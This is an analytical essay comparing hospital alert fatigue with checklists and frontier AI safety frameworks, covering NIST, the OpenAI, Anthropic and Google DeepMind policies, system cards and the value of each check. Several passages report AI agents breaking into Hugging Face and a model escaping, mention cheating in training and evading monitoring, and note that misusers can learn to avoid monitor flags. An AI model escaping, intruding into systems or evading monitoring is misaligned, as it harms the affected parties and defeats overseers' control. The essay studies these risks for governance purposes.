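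An alert's severity label doesn't always help either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of the alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, but that the doctor had not acted in those cases.

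Doctors also seem to be selective about which alerts they dismiss. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Doctors overrode 69% of alerts for the least urgent patients and 57% for the most urgent. If they overrode alerts only because constant exposure had numbed them, the patient's condition should have made no difference. Senior doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts than trainees (56% against 64%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that people override alerts because they already know the information in them.

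The harm that follows a wrong override is a better measure, but few researchers have collected data on it. Five of the studies in Poly's review did, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of outcomes after allergy alerts, in which overrides rarely led to harm.

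### False alarms and rare dangers

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on the screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the rate for a typical patient may differ. Many of the true alarms did not require treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 alarms were true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

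Those 12 alarms signaled life-threatening events in six patients, so the hospital could not just switch the alarm off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, describes staff elsewhere deliberately disabling alarms that exhausted them. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Drew and colleagues counted the alarms nurses faced but did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures do not measure fatigue.

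When danger is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are dangerous, and a test catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous cases and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 51 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 98% of the time and would miss every danger. A reviewer who followed probability matching would act on about 2% of the flags and catch about two of the 99 dangers.

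| Dangerous cases in 100,000 | Share of them the test catches | Share of harmless cases it flags | Real flags | False flags | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1 in 51 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% | 990 | 4,950 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |

The last row shows a stricter threshold, which misses nine more dangers than the original test but produces a fifth as many false flags. It is the safer choice if the lighter load makes reviewers at least 10% better at recognising the dangers it still flags, for example by raising the share they act on from 50% to 55%. If reviewers are no more attentive, the stricter test just misses more dangers. The main question for trials of alert reduction is therefore whether people pay more attention when a hospital removes alerts.

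### Removing and ranking alerts

In January 2014, a hospital in Baltimore switched off all drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts that doctors and other staff accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

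That rise in acceptance could have come from removing alerts, without staff becoming more attentive. Among orders with a single alert, they accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 after it (3.9%). If they had always accepted about 175 severe alerts, dropping the intermediate ones would have produced this rise. If staff had become more attentive, acceptance of other alerts should also have improved, but it stayed at 7.7% for duplicate prescriptions and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies. The hospital also lost more than 200 interaction alerts that staff would have acted on. Knight and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed any patients.

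In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed. These alerts apparently had little effect, which is a good reason to remove them, but the result gives no sign that doctors used the remaining alerts better. In the study's survey, 55% of doctors said they dismissed alerts without reading them.

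Another remedy is to keep the alerts but make the most serious ones harder to ignore. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same software to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and used a hard stop, which blocks the order, for the most severe, while the other displayed all alerts alike. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers, compared with 34% at the other.

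The 100% acceptance rate is largely explained by the hard stop, which doctors couldn't override. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative. Doctors accepted 29% of these at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. But the hospitals may differ in other ways, and the comparison covers doctors' responses, not patients' health. A hard stop also prevents correct overrides, so a hospital should use it only for the few alerts it is very sure of.

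Alerts can also appear without interrupting anyone. In Seoul, they appeared as a line of text in the order form, and doctors could keep typing. Yoo and colleagues point out that the overall override rate of 64% was lower than in many earlier studies, but they had no comparison group of doctors who received interrupting alerts.

Choosing a few reliable alerts from the start may work better than pruning a long list. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) describes a pilot trial of alerts for certain blood thinners. The designers included only alerts that reflected a clear consensus about correct prescribing, and tested them with users first. Prescribers changed the order after 34% of the 243 alerts. That is nearly five times the acceptance rate in Baltimore, though the drugs and hospitals were different.

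The strongest evidence on patient safety comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, which switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses after adjustment (interval 5% to 18%). *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) also reports that staff monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

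This trial measured something much closer to harm than an acceptance rate is. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the researchers introduced a short list of them, so the 12% combines the benefit of removing poor alerts with the benefit of adding good ones. The result supports having a few relevant alerts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having fewer.

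*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (August 2026) describes an American study in which staff adjusted the heart and breathing rate limits on bedside monitors by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, and the review says this did not compromise safety. In San Francisco, however, only six patients in a month had the sustained tachycardia that the alarm is meant to detect. Only a very large study could show whether wider limits delayed the response to one or two such patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (October 2026) similarly says that reducing the number of alarms is not enough if the important ones arrive late.

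### Alerts, checklists and automated flags

That same review warns against treating studies of monitor alarms as direct evidence about alerts in patient records, because the signals, urgency and setting differ. Checklists differ even more because they don't interrupt other work, so findings about interruptions and hard stops have little bearing on them. The New York study is also no basis for predicting that a 20th checklist item will cut adherence to the other 19 by 30%.

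The tendency to learn which checks never find anything does carry over, as the British staff learned with the resuscitation trolley. If an AI company asks the same question at every release and always gets the same answer, it should expect its reviewers to treat that question as the staff treated the trolley check. The question may still belong on the checklist if the rare failure would be catastrophic, as with the 12 tachycardia alarms in San Francisco, but then somebody has to verify that reviewers actually do the check.

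The base-rate arithmetic applies directly to software that scans an AI model's conversations or actions and sends suspicious ones to a person, but it has little to do with a checklist that reviewers complete a few times a year. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software is as accurate as the test in the first row of the table, the person gets 51 flags for each real danger. A company can adjust the threshold, merge repeated flags about the same behaviour and interrupt people only for the worst, as hospitals have done. But unlike a hospital patient, someone misusing a model may learn what triggers a flag and avoid it, so a threshold that worked last month may miss more dangers this month.

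A company can also check its reviewers the way Slight and colleagues checked doctors, by having someone else judge a sample of the flags they dismissed. The sample has to be large. If a reviewer had dismissed all 5,094 flags without reading them, a random sample of 100 would contain about two real dangers on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none.

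## What AI developers are asked to assess

A company that releases a frontier model uses several lists at once. Broad governance lists cover ordinary harms, such as privacy breaches and biased decisions, as well as catastrophes. Frontier safety frameworks, and the laws modelled on them, concentrate on a few severe risks. A valid objection to the length of a broad governance list may therefore not apply to a frontier framework.

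### Broad governance lists

The best-known broad list is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and open to any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST divides it into 72 outcomes that an organisation should reach, including assigning responsibility for risks, documenting what a system can't do, and deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead.

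In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images and the like. It lists 12 risks, including copyright infringement, leaks of personal data, environmental damage, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. NIST suggests just over 200 actions for managing them, down from more than 400 in a draft three months earlier. A few of these actions could stop a release, such as setting a minimum level of performance for approving a deployment.

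NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist, but companies often have to answer for them as if they were. In *Timeless Compliance*, a 2026 SecurityWeek column, Matt Honea writes that the framework has become the default way for North American companies to show that they manage AI risk. Honea, the chief information security officer of the health care AI company Hippocratic AI, thinks the frameworks largely agree with one another and that problems arise when people turn them into questionnaires and audits.

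### Frontier frameworks

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

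OpenAI puts an ability on this list only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit these criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a separate list of five abilities that need more research. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its work.

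OpenAI's review starts with automated tests, and for each one the company decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the question needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report must match each route to severe harm with safeguards and give evidence that they work.

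OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might already have reached that level.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI's document for legal purposes, sets a far lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference.

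The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. OpenAI has not set risk tiers for manipulation, as it has for the other three risks, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The requirement has therefore added an assessment that could hardly stop a release at present, but it may still be worth having if it makes OpenAI develop a usable test.

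According to METR, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was current in December 2025, covers five areas: the same weapons threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For each route to severe harm, Google DeepMind sets its threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. It also commits to conditions for halting deployment and development.

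Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, its ninth version in under three years and its fifth that year. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and issues Risk Reports that quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) states in its list of changes to the policy that it can still pause development even when the policy does not require it.

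### The laws built on them

GovAI notes that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The state sets no thresholds itself, so only the company's own framework can stop a release.

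New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is modelled closely on SB 53 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer had to comply with it in December 2026.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice is for companies whose general-purpose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives them a recognised way to meet their duties under the Act. Under one of the chapter's ten commitments, a signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

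### How many requirements each list contains

The table counts each item that a document numbers or names as one requirement, using the broadest items that a reviewer could answer separately. Anthropic's policy changes often, so the table instead counts the risk judgements in the company's September 2026 system card.

| Document | Who answers | Requirements | How many can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
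| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to | 72 outcomes | 1 |
| NIST generative AI profile | Any organisation that chooses to | Just over 200 actions | A few |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 10 commitments | 1 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 10 topics | None directly |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 6 thresholds | 6 |
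| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | 4 risk categories | 4, one without tiers |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | 5 risk areas | Up to 5 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 4 risk judgements | No set number |

These totals, like those for the WHO checklist, depend on how each document divides its contents. Each of the EU's ten commitments, for example, contains several measures. But NIST's 200 actions would still outnumber OpenAI's six thresholds under any method of counting.

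### Is "too long" a fair charge?

The criticism of NIST's documents is fair if someone turns them into a form that every team must complete for every system. A small company with a customer-service chatbot would then spend most of its time on actions that have little to do with its product. The criticism is less fair if the company chooses the actions that suit its product, as NIST intended. Only one of the 72 outcomes is a decision about whether to go ahead, but that is not a fault, because many of the others supply the facts for that decision.

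The frontier frameworks have fewer items than a surgical checklist, so it is hard to call them too long. Their burden comes from the work behind each item. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes up more than 60 pages and relies on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. Cutting the number of risks from four to three would save a lot of reading, but the framework would no longer cover one of the risks it was written to address.

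Frameworks for frontier AI aren't always limited to a short list of severe risks either. METR points out that those of Cohere and NVIDIA, two other AI companies, emphasise risks in particular fields and don't deal only with catastrophes. Cohere's covers insecure code and unlawful discrimination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists both biased outputs and cyberattacks as risks of frontier AI. Bias can do serious harm to many people, but a team that has to assess it in the same review has less time for other risks.

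Frequent assessments can burden developers as much as long ones. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its staff test the model better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

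Anthropic therefore relaxed a requirement so that its staff could do the check properly, which is the trade-off the attention model predicts. But Anthropic was judging its own lapse, and it published no comparison of the tests before and after the change. With a longer interval between tests, a dangerous new ability could also go unnoticed for longer.

### What a system card contains

Developers report the evidence behind a release in its system card. The card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses the card in detail, but the reviewer admits to skipping parts of it.

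*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card for the November model. The card starts with how Anthropic trained the model, then reports the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for. It then covers cybersecurity, safeguards against harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The alignment part covers cheating during training, escapes from test environments, honesty and attempts to evade monitoring, among much else. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

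Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research or cyber defence have to apply. So the assessment affected whether Anthropic released the model, who got it, and with which safeguards.

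Anthropic also based the release on its judgements that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold, that the risk from misalignment remained low, and that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version defines CB-2 as the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons.

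The evidence on biology was mixed. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have put it above.

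Mowshowitz rejects the judgement on AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In April, Anthropic had clarified that its threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and its August Risk Report lists a further change to the threshold. METR's estimate may not measure quite the same thing. But with the best estimate so close to the threshold, the verdict depends heavily on how the company defines it, and hundreds of pages of other results can't settle that definition.

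A long document can easily misstate an important finding, as the June card did. Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary on June 25 because it had described the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section concluded "very low". In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about how its models behave. Anyone who had relied on the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change.

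### Do assessments change decisions?

Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity is the clearest recent case of an assessment changing the terms of a release. OpenAI at first thought the model might have reached that level, and concluded that it had after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. OpenAI's own rules then required stronger safeguards, though nobody can say how much harm they will prevent.

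The six thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measure what a model is able to do. OpenAI considers alignment later, as part of the evidence that safeguards would hold. A checklist shortened to the headline risks those thresholds cover would leave the company without evidence of how the model behaves.

The pause in August is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it both to early evidence that Astra might be Critical and to the incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence came from an assessment but the break-in was an accident, so we can't tell whether the assessment alone would have led to the pause.

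Constantin reports that after one of its models escaped, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing needs and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI had not run such monitoring on the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A wrong assessment can therefore do more damage than a missing one if people use it to decide which other protections to leave off.

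A company can also stop without a failed test, and the thresholds in the table can't ensure that it is ready to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on its developers' readiness to stop at signs of trouble, or on rules that make them stop.

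These cases come largely from what the companies chose to announce. A developer has much more reason to publicise a release it held back for safety than a worrying result it overrode. So the cases show that assessments sometimes matter, but they can't show how often.

### Studies of checklists, impact assessments and audits

Research on more ordinary AI reviews is more systematic, but it reveals little about harm. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. The practitioners thought that a checklist could formalize work that had depended on a few committed individuals, and could support people who wanted to raise a concern. They also warned that it would fail if it did not fit how teams already worked.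 Surgical staff said something similar about WHO's list. But the researchers collected opinions about a checklist that nobody had yet used on a product, so they could not observe whether it changed any products.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 scenarios that raised ethical problems. Telling participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no measurable difference to their answers. A code of ethics is vaguer than a checklist, and reading scenarios is not the same as working under a deadline, but the result still counts against the idea that showing people a list of principles improves their decisions.

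Much of the research on impact assessments, in which an organisation describes a system's likely effects before using it, concerns the forms. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl et al., 2023) compares 38 assessments by purpose, scope and procedure. Such a comparison can help people write better forms. To learn whether impact assessments change anything, researchers would need to follow similar projects with and without one and record which projects the organisation altered or cancelled.

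Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

This doesn't prove that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers judge whether their tools influence decisions enough to count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or was exempt. The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit, so an employer could comply fully and keep using a biased tool, although publishing the audit might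 embarrass it into changing.

None of these four studies measured whether fewer people were harmed. Researchers could measure this for bias audits by comparing how similar employers with and without an audit treat job applicants, though it would be difficult. Severe harms are too rare for such a comparison, so researchers would have to settle for counting the decisions changed or flaws found.

### The 300-question questionnaire

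Honea criticizes the security questionnaires that companies send to suppliers of AI. He describes forms with 300 questions, half of which begin "describe your approach to…", and thinks that almost none would catch a real failure. Suppliers answer in prose, so the answers don't distinguish a careful company from one with a good technical writer. The answers go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model. Companies also send the same form to the maker of a marketing chatbot and the maker of a system that helps doctors decide on treatment.

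He would keep a question only if the supplier can answer it with evidence, such as a log or a test report, and if a bad answer would change the customer's decision. He would also match the number of questions to the risk, prefer answers that a reviewer can score, and reuse the same evidence for every framework. His own list fits on a card and includes questions about where data goes, how often the supplier tests the model, what the system can do without a person's approval, and what happens when it goes wrong. Most of the eight questions have two or three parts, for a total of 19 parts.

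Honea's opinion is informed by experience, but he works for a company that sells AI and would presumably prefer shorter forms. He gives no data on how many failures either kind of questionnaire has caught. He modeled his card on the WHO checklist, but he cites only the pilot study's dramatic results and not the disappointing ones from Ontario. The card is meant for customers buying a product, so it has no question about weapons or loss of control. His point about prose is still convincing, because a reviewer can't check an essay the way a nurse can count sponges.

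A good reply to Honea is that a long record has readers other than the evaluator. An auditor may need one answer out of 300, and nobody knows in advance which one. After an accident, a court may want to know what a supplier told its customer about a particular safeguard, and it can't hold the supplier to an answer if nobody asked the question. The public benefits too. Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's judgement on AI research because the company had published its reasoning, and readers could see the error in the June summary because the detailed section contradicted it.

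This reply justifies keeping a long record, but not making evaluators read or write all of it before a release. If the same few people have to handle the record and run the tests, they have less time for the tests. Much of the record could come straight from logs and test results, which are also what an auditor or a court can best rely on. Honea proposes something similar, a standard model card with fixed fields that a developer would fill in once and keep up to date. He thinks it could replace the first 50 questions of every assessment, which would leave the evaluator with fewer essays to read.

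## Which items matter most when the risk is severe

If evaluators don't have time to read the whole record before a release, somebody has to decide which items they must examine closely. The obvious candidates are critical items, whose failure could lead to severe harm and whose answers can change the deployment decision. A critical item should pass four tests:

1. The harm it guards against is severe.
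2. The answer could come back bad.
3. A bad answer would change the decision.
4. No other check reliably catches the same fault.

Matt Honea, the critic of 300-question forms, would apply the third test to every question. He estimates in SecurityWeek that this would eliminate half the questions in most questionnaires he has seen, though he bases this on impression rather than a count.

An evaluation might test whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The harm could be severe, but whether the result could be bad depends on what the company already knows. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. If a successor is clearly more capable, the only plausible answer to whether it has reached High is yes, so that question is no longer critical. The answer to whether it has reached OpenAI's top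 level, as Astra did, can still change the safeguards.

An evaluation of whether safeguards hold is a stronger candidate, at least for a model with dangerous abilities. Testers try to get past the protections that stop the model from helping with, say, a biological weapon, and they may well succeed. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that such protections tend to fail within minutes or days of a model's release. Their paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, but they speak only for themselves. If a model has no dangerous abilities, an attacker gains little by getting past its safeguards, so the item isn't critical.

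Most documentation fields are not critical. Any supplier can fill in "describe your approach to model security", so the answer is unlikely to reveal a problem. Honea would ask instead for the logged settings of the live system. But a field that records which version of the model the evaluators tested, and with which safeguards switched on, could be critical. If that version differs from the one the company is about to release, the other results may not apply to the release, and the mismatch might not show up in any other item on the list.

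### What a check is worth

A rough calculation, here with invented figures, combines the four tests into one number. Suppose a model's safeguard has a 2% chance of a serious defect. A check detects 70% of such defects, and acting on the warning averts 1,000 units of harm. The check also raises a false alarm for 5% of sound safeguards, and every delay causes 5 units of harm.

The check averts 0.02 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 14 units of harm on average. It raises a real alarm in 1.4% of releases and a false one in 4.9%. The resulting delays reduce that benefit by 0.063 × 5, or about 0.3 units, for a net value of about 13.7.

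The company should delay after every one of these alarms, even though only 22% are real. Acting on an alarm averts 222 units of harm on average, compared with 5 units lost to the delay. Doctors are often right to dismiss drug alerts, but reviewers who dismissed severe-risk alarms in the same way would make a serious mistake, even though most of their dismissals would turn out to be correct.

| Change to the example | Net value of the check |
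|---|---|
| No change | 13.7 |
| The company acts on only half the alarms | 6.8 |
| The release goes ahead whatever the check finds | 0 |
| Another check has already found 90% of the defects, and staff have fixed them | 1.1 |
| The check detects 35% of defects instead of 70% | 6.7 |
| The chance of a defect is 1 in 5,000 | −0.1 |
| The chance is 1 in 5,000 and the harm is 1,000,000 units | 139.7 |

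Zero overstates the check's value, because it ignores the staff time that the check takes. A company may also want to act on a bad answer but lack the money to do so. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic originally promised in its policy to manage its finances so that it could pause training, but dropped the promise in a later version. Its pause on new releases in November 2026 suggests that it could afford at least that kind of pause.

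The last two rows show why a check that nearly always passes can still be critical. A one-in-5,000 defect is well worth checking for if it would cause a million units of harm, but not worth it if it would cause 1,000. Because a company can't measure a probability that small, its ranking of the rarest dangers depends heavily on judgement.

The calculation also leaves out false reassurance. A clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 2% to about 0.6%. If staff treat that as zero and remove another protection, the check can do more harm than good.

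### The argument for a short list

The case for giving evaluators a short list has four premises: their attention is limited, items differ greatly in value, evaluators can't pick out the important ones unaided, and whoever writes the list can identify those items beforehand.

The first premise is true, though attention doesn't always run out quickly. The doctors who marked medical students lost almost no accuracy when their checklist doubled in length. People who evaluate AI have much more to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages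 and files. They used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. AI can do much of the reading, but somebody then has to check its work.

Items also almost certainly differ in value. A question that catches a failed safeguard could prevent a catastrophe, but one that can't change any decision is worth nothing to the evaluator. Nobody has measured how much real items are worth, and medical evidence helps little. In the Indian childbirth data, no single practice predicted survival, but there were too few deaths to say much about any one practice.

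There is little direct evidence about whether evaluators can rank items by importance. OpenAI's staff can evidently rank their findings after seeing the results, since the GPT-5.6 system card opens with the six most important things to know. Recognising an important result as it arrives is harder. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders investigated an early sign of the July break-in and let the work continue. If evaluators could always rank items correctly, a long list would do little harm, as in the attention model.

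The last premise is in tension with the one before it, because the people who write an AI company's list may be the same people who use it. They may still rank items better as authors than as evaluators, since they have more time, no imminent launch, and the chance to consult outsiders and study past accidents. But WHO's designers could draw on long experience of what surgical teams forget, while designers of AI reviews have only a few years of incidents, from models much less capable than the next one will be.

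Checklist designers can still identify some important items. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were obvious candidates early on, and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold later changed the terms of Astra's release. That is a reason to reserve evaluators' time for a few such items, but a much weaker reason to delete everything else, because the designers may have misjudged what they delete.

### Hazards that nobody listed

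Collman and colleagues compare frontier AI development to walking into a minefield. A developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that most made some attempt at the first task and almost none at the third.

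Their deeper objection is that the dangers people can describe well enough to list are not a representative sample of all dangers. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues argue that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small.

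A threshold can also be too narrow. Google DeepMind looks for a minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause or enable each severe harm, but more than one set may be enough. A model might help someone make a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, is exceptionally good at learning new skills, or can plan the work and delegate it. Capabilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. Safeguards against the first danger may not protect against the second.

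Covering most of the dangers may not be enough either. If a capable adversary searches for the gap, a defence that protects 99% of the weak points could succeed only 1% of the time. A company then learns little from the average value of each item, because the adversary will attack wherever an item is missing.

This is a strong argument against treating a completed short list as proof of safety, but a weaker argument for a long one, because 200 items can't cover a hazard nobody has thought of any better than six can. Adding an item helps only if it covers something the list doesn't already cover.

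A partial answer is to include an open question about what the model might do that none of the listed tests would show, and what has surprised the people working with it. WHO's checklist includes similar questions about the team's concerns, but many hospitals removed them. Collman and colleagues describe a stronger practice in the petroleum industry, where staff investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones. Managers must then explicitly sign off on each documented risk or have a plan to reduce it.

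People answer an open question in prose and can always write "nothing", which is the weakness Honea complains about. An open question also reveals only hazards that somebody already half suspects. For other hazards, a developer needs a margin of safety and protections that work without anyone knowing the danger in advance, such as isolating the model and being able to shut it down.

Collman and colleagues also want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they create, including the risk from unknown hazards, and how much risk they consider acceptable. They ask for the reliability of safeguards and the rates of false alarms and missed dangers. They accept that some of these numbers would be guesses, but argue that omitting them implies that whatever the framework doesn't cover is small enough to ignore.

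The request for numbers is reasonable, because anyone who ranks the items by importance already relies on rough versions of the same quantities, as the 13.7-unit example shows. But a guess about an unknown hazard can't be checked against past results, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to guess low. Publishing the guess would at least let outsiders dispute it. Anthropic's Risk Reports now address part of the complaint about that company, and OpenAI has replaced the 2023 framework that the three reviewed. Neither change shows that either company has thought of every serious hazard.

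### Which item would have exposed the July 2026 break-in?

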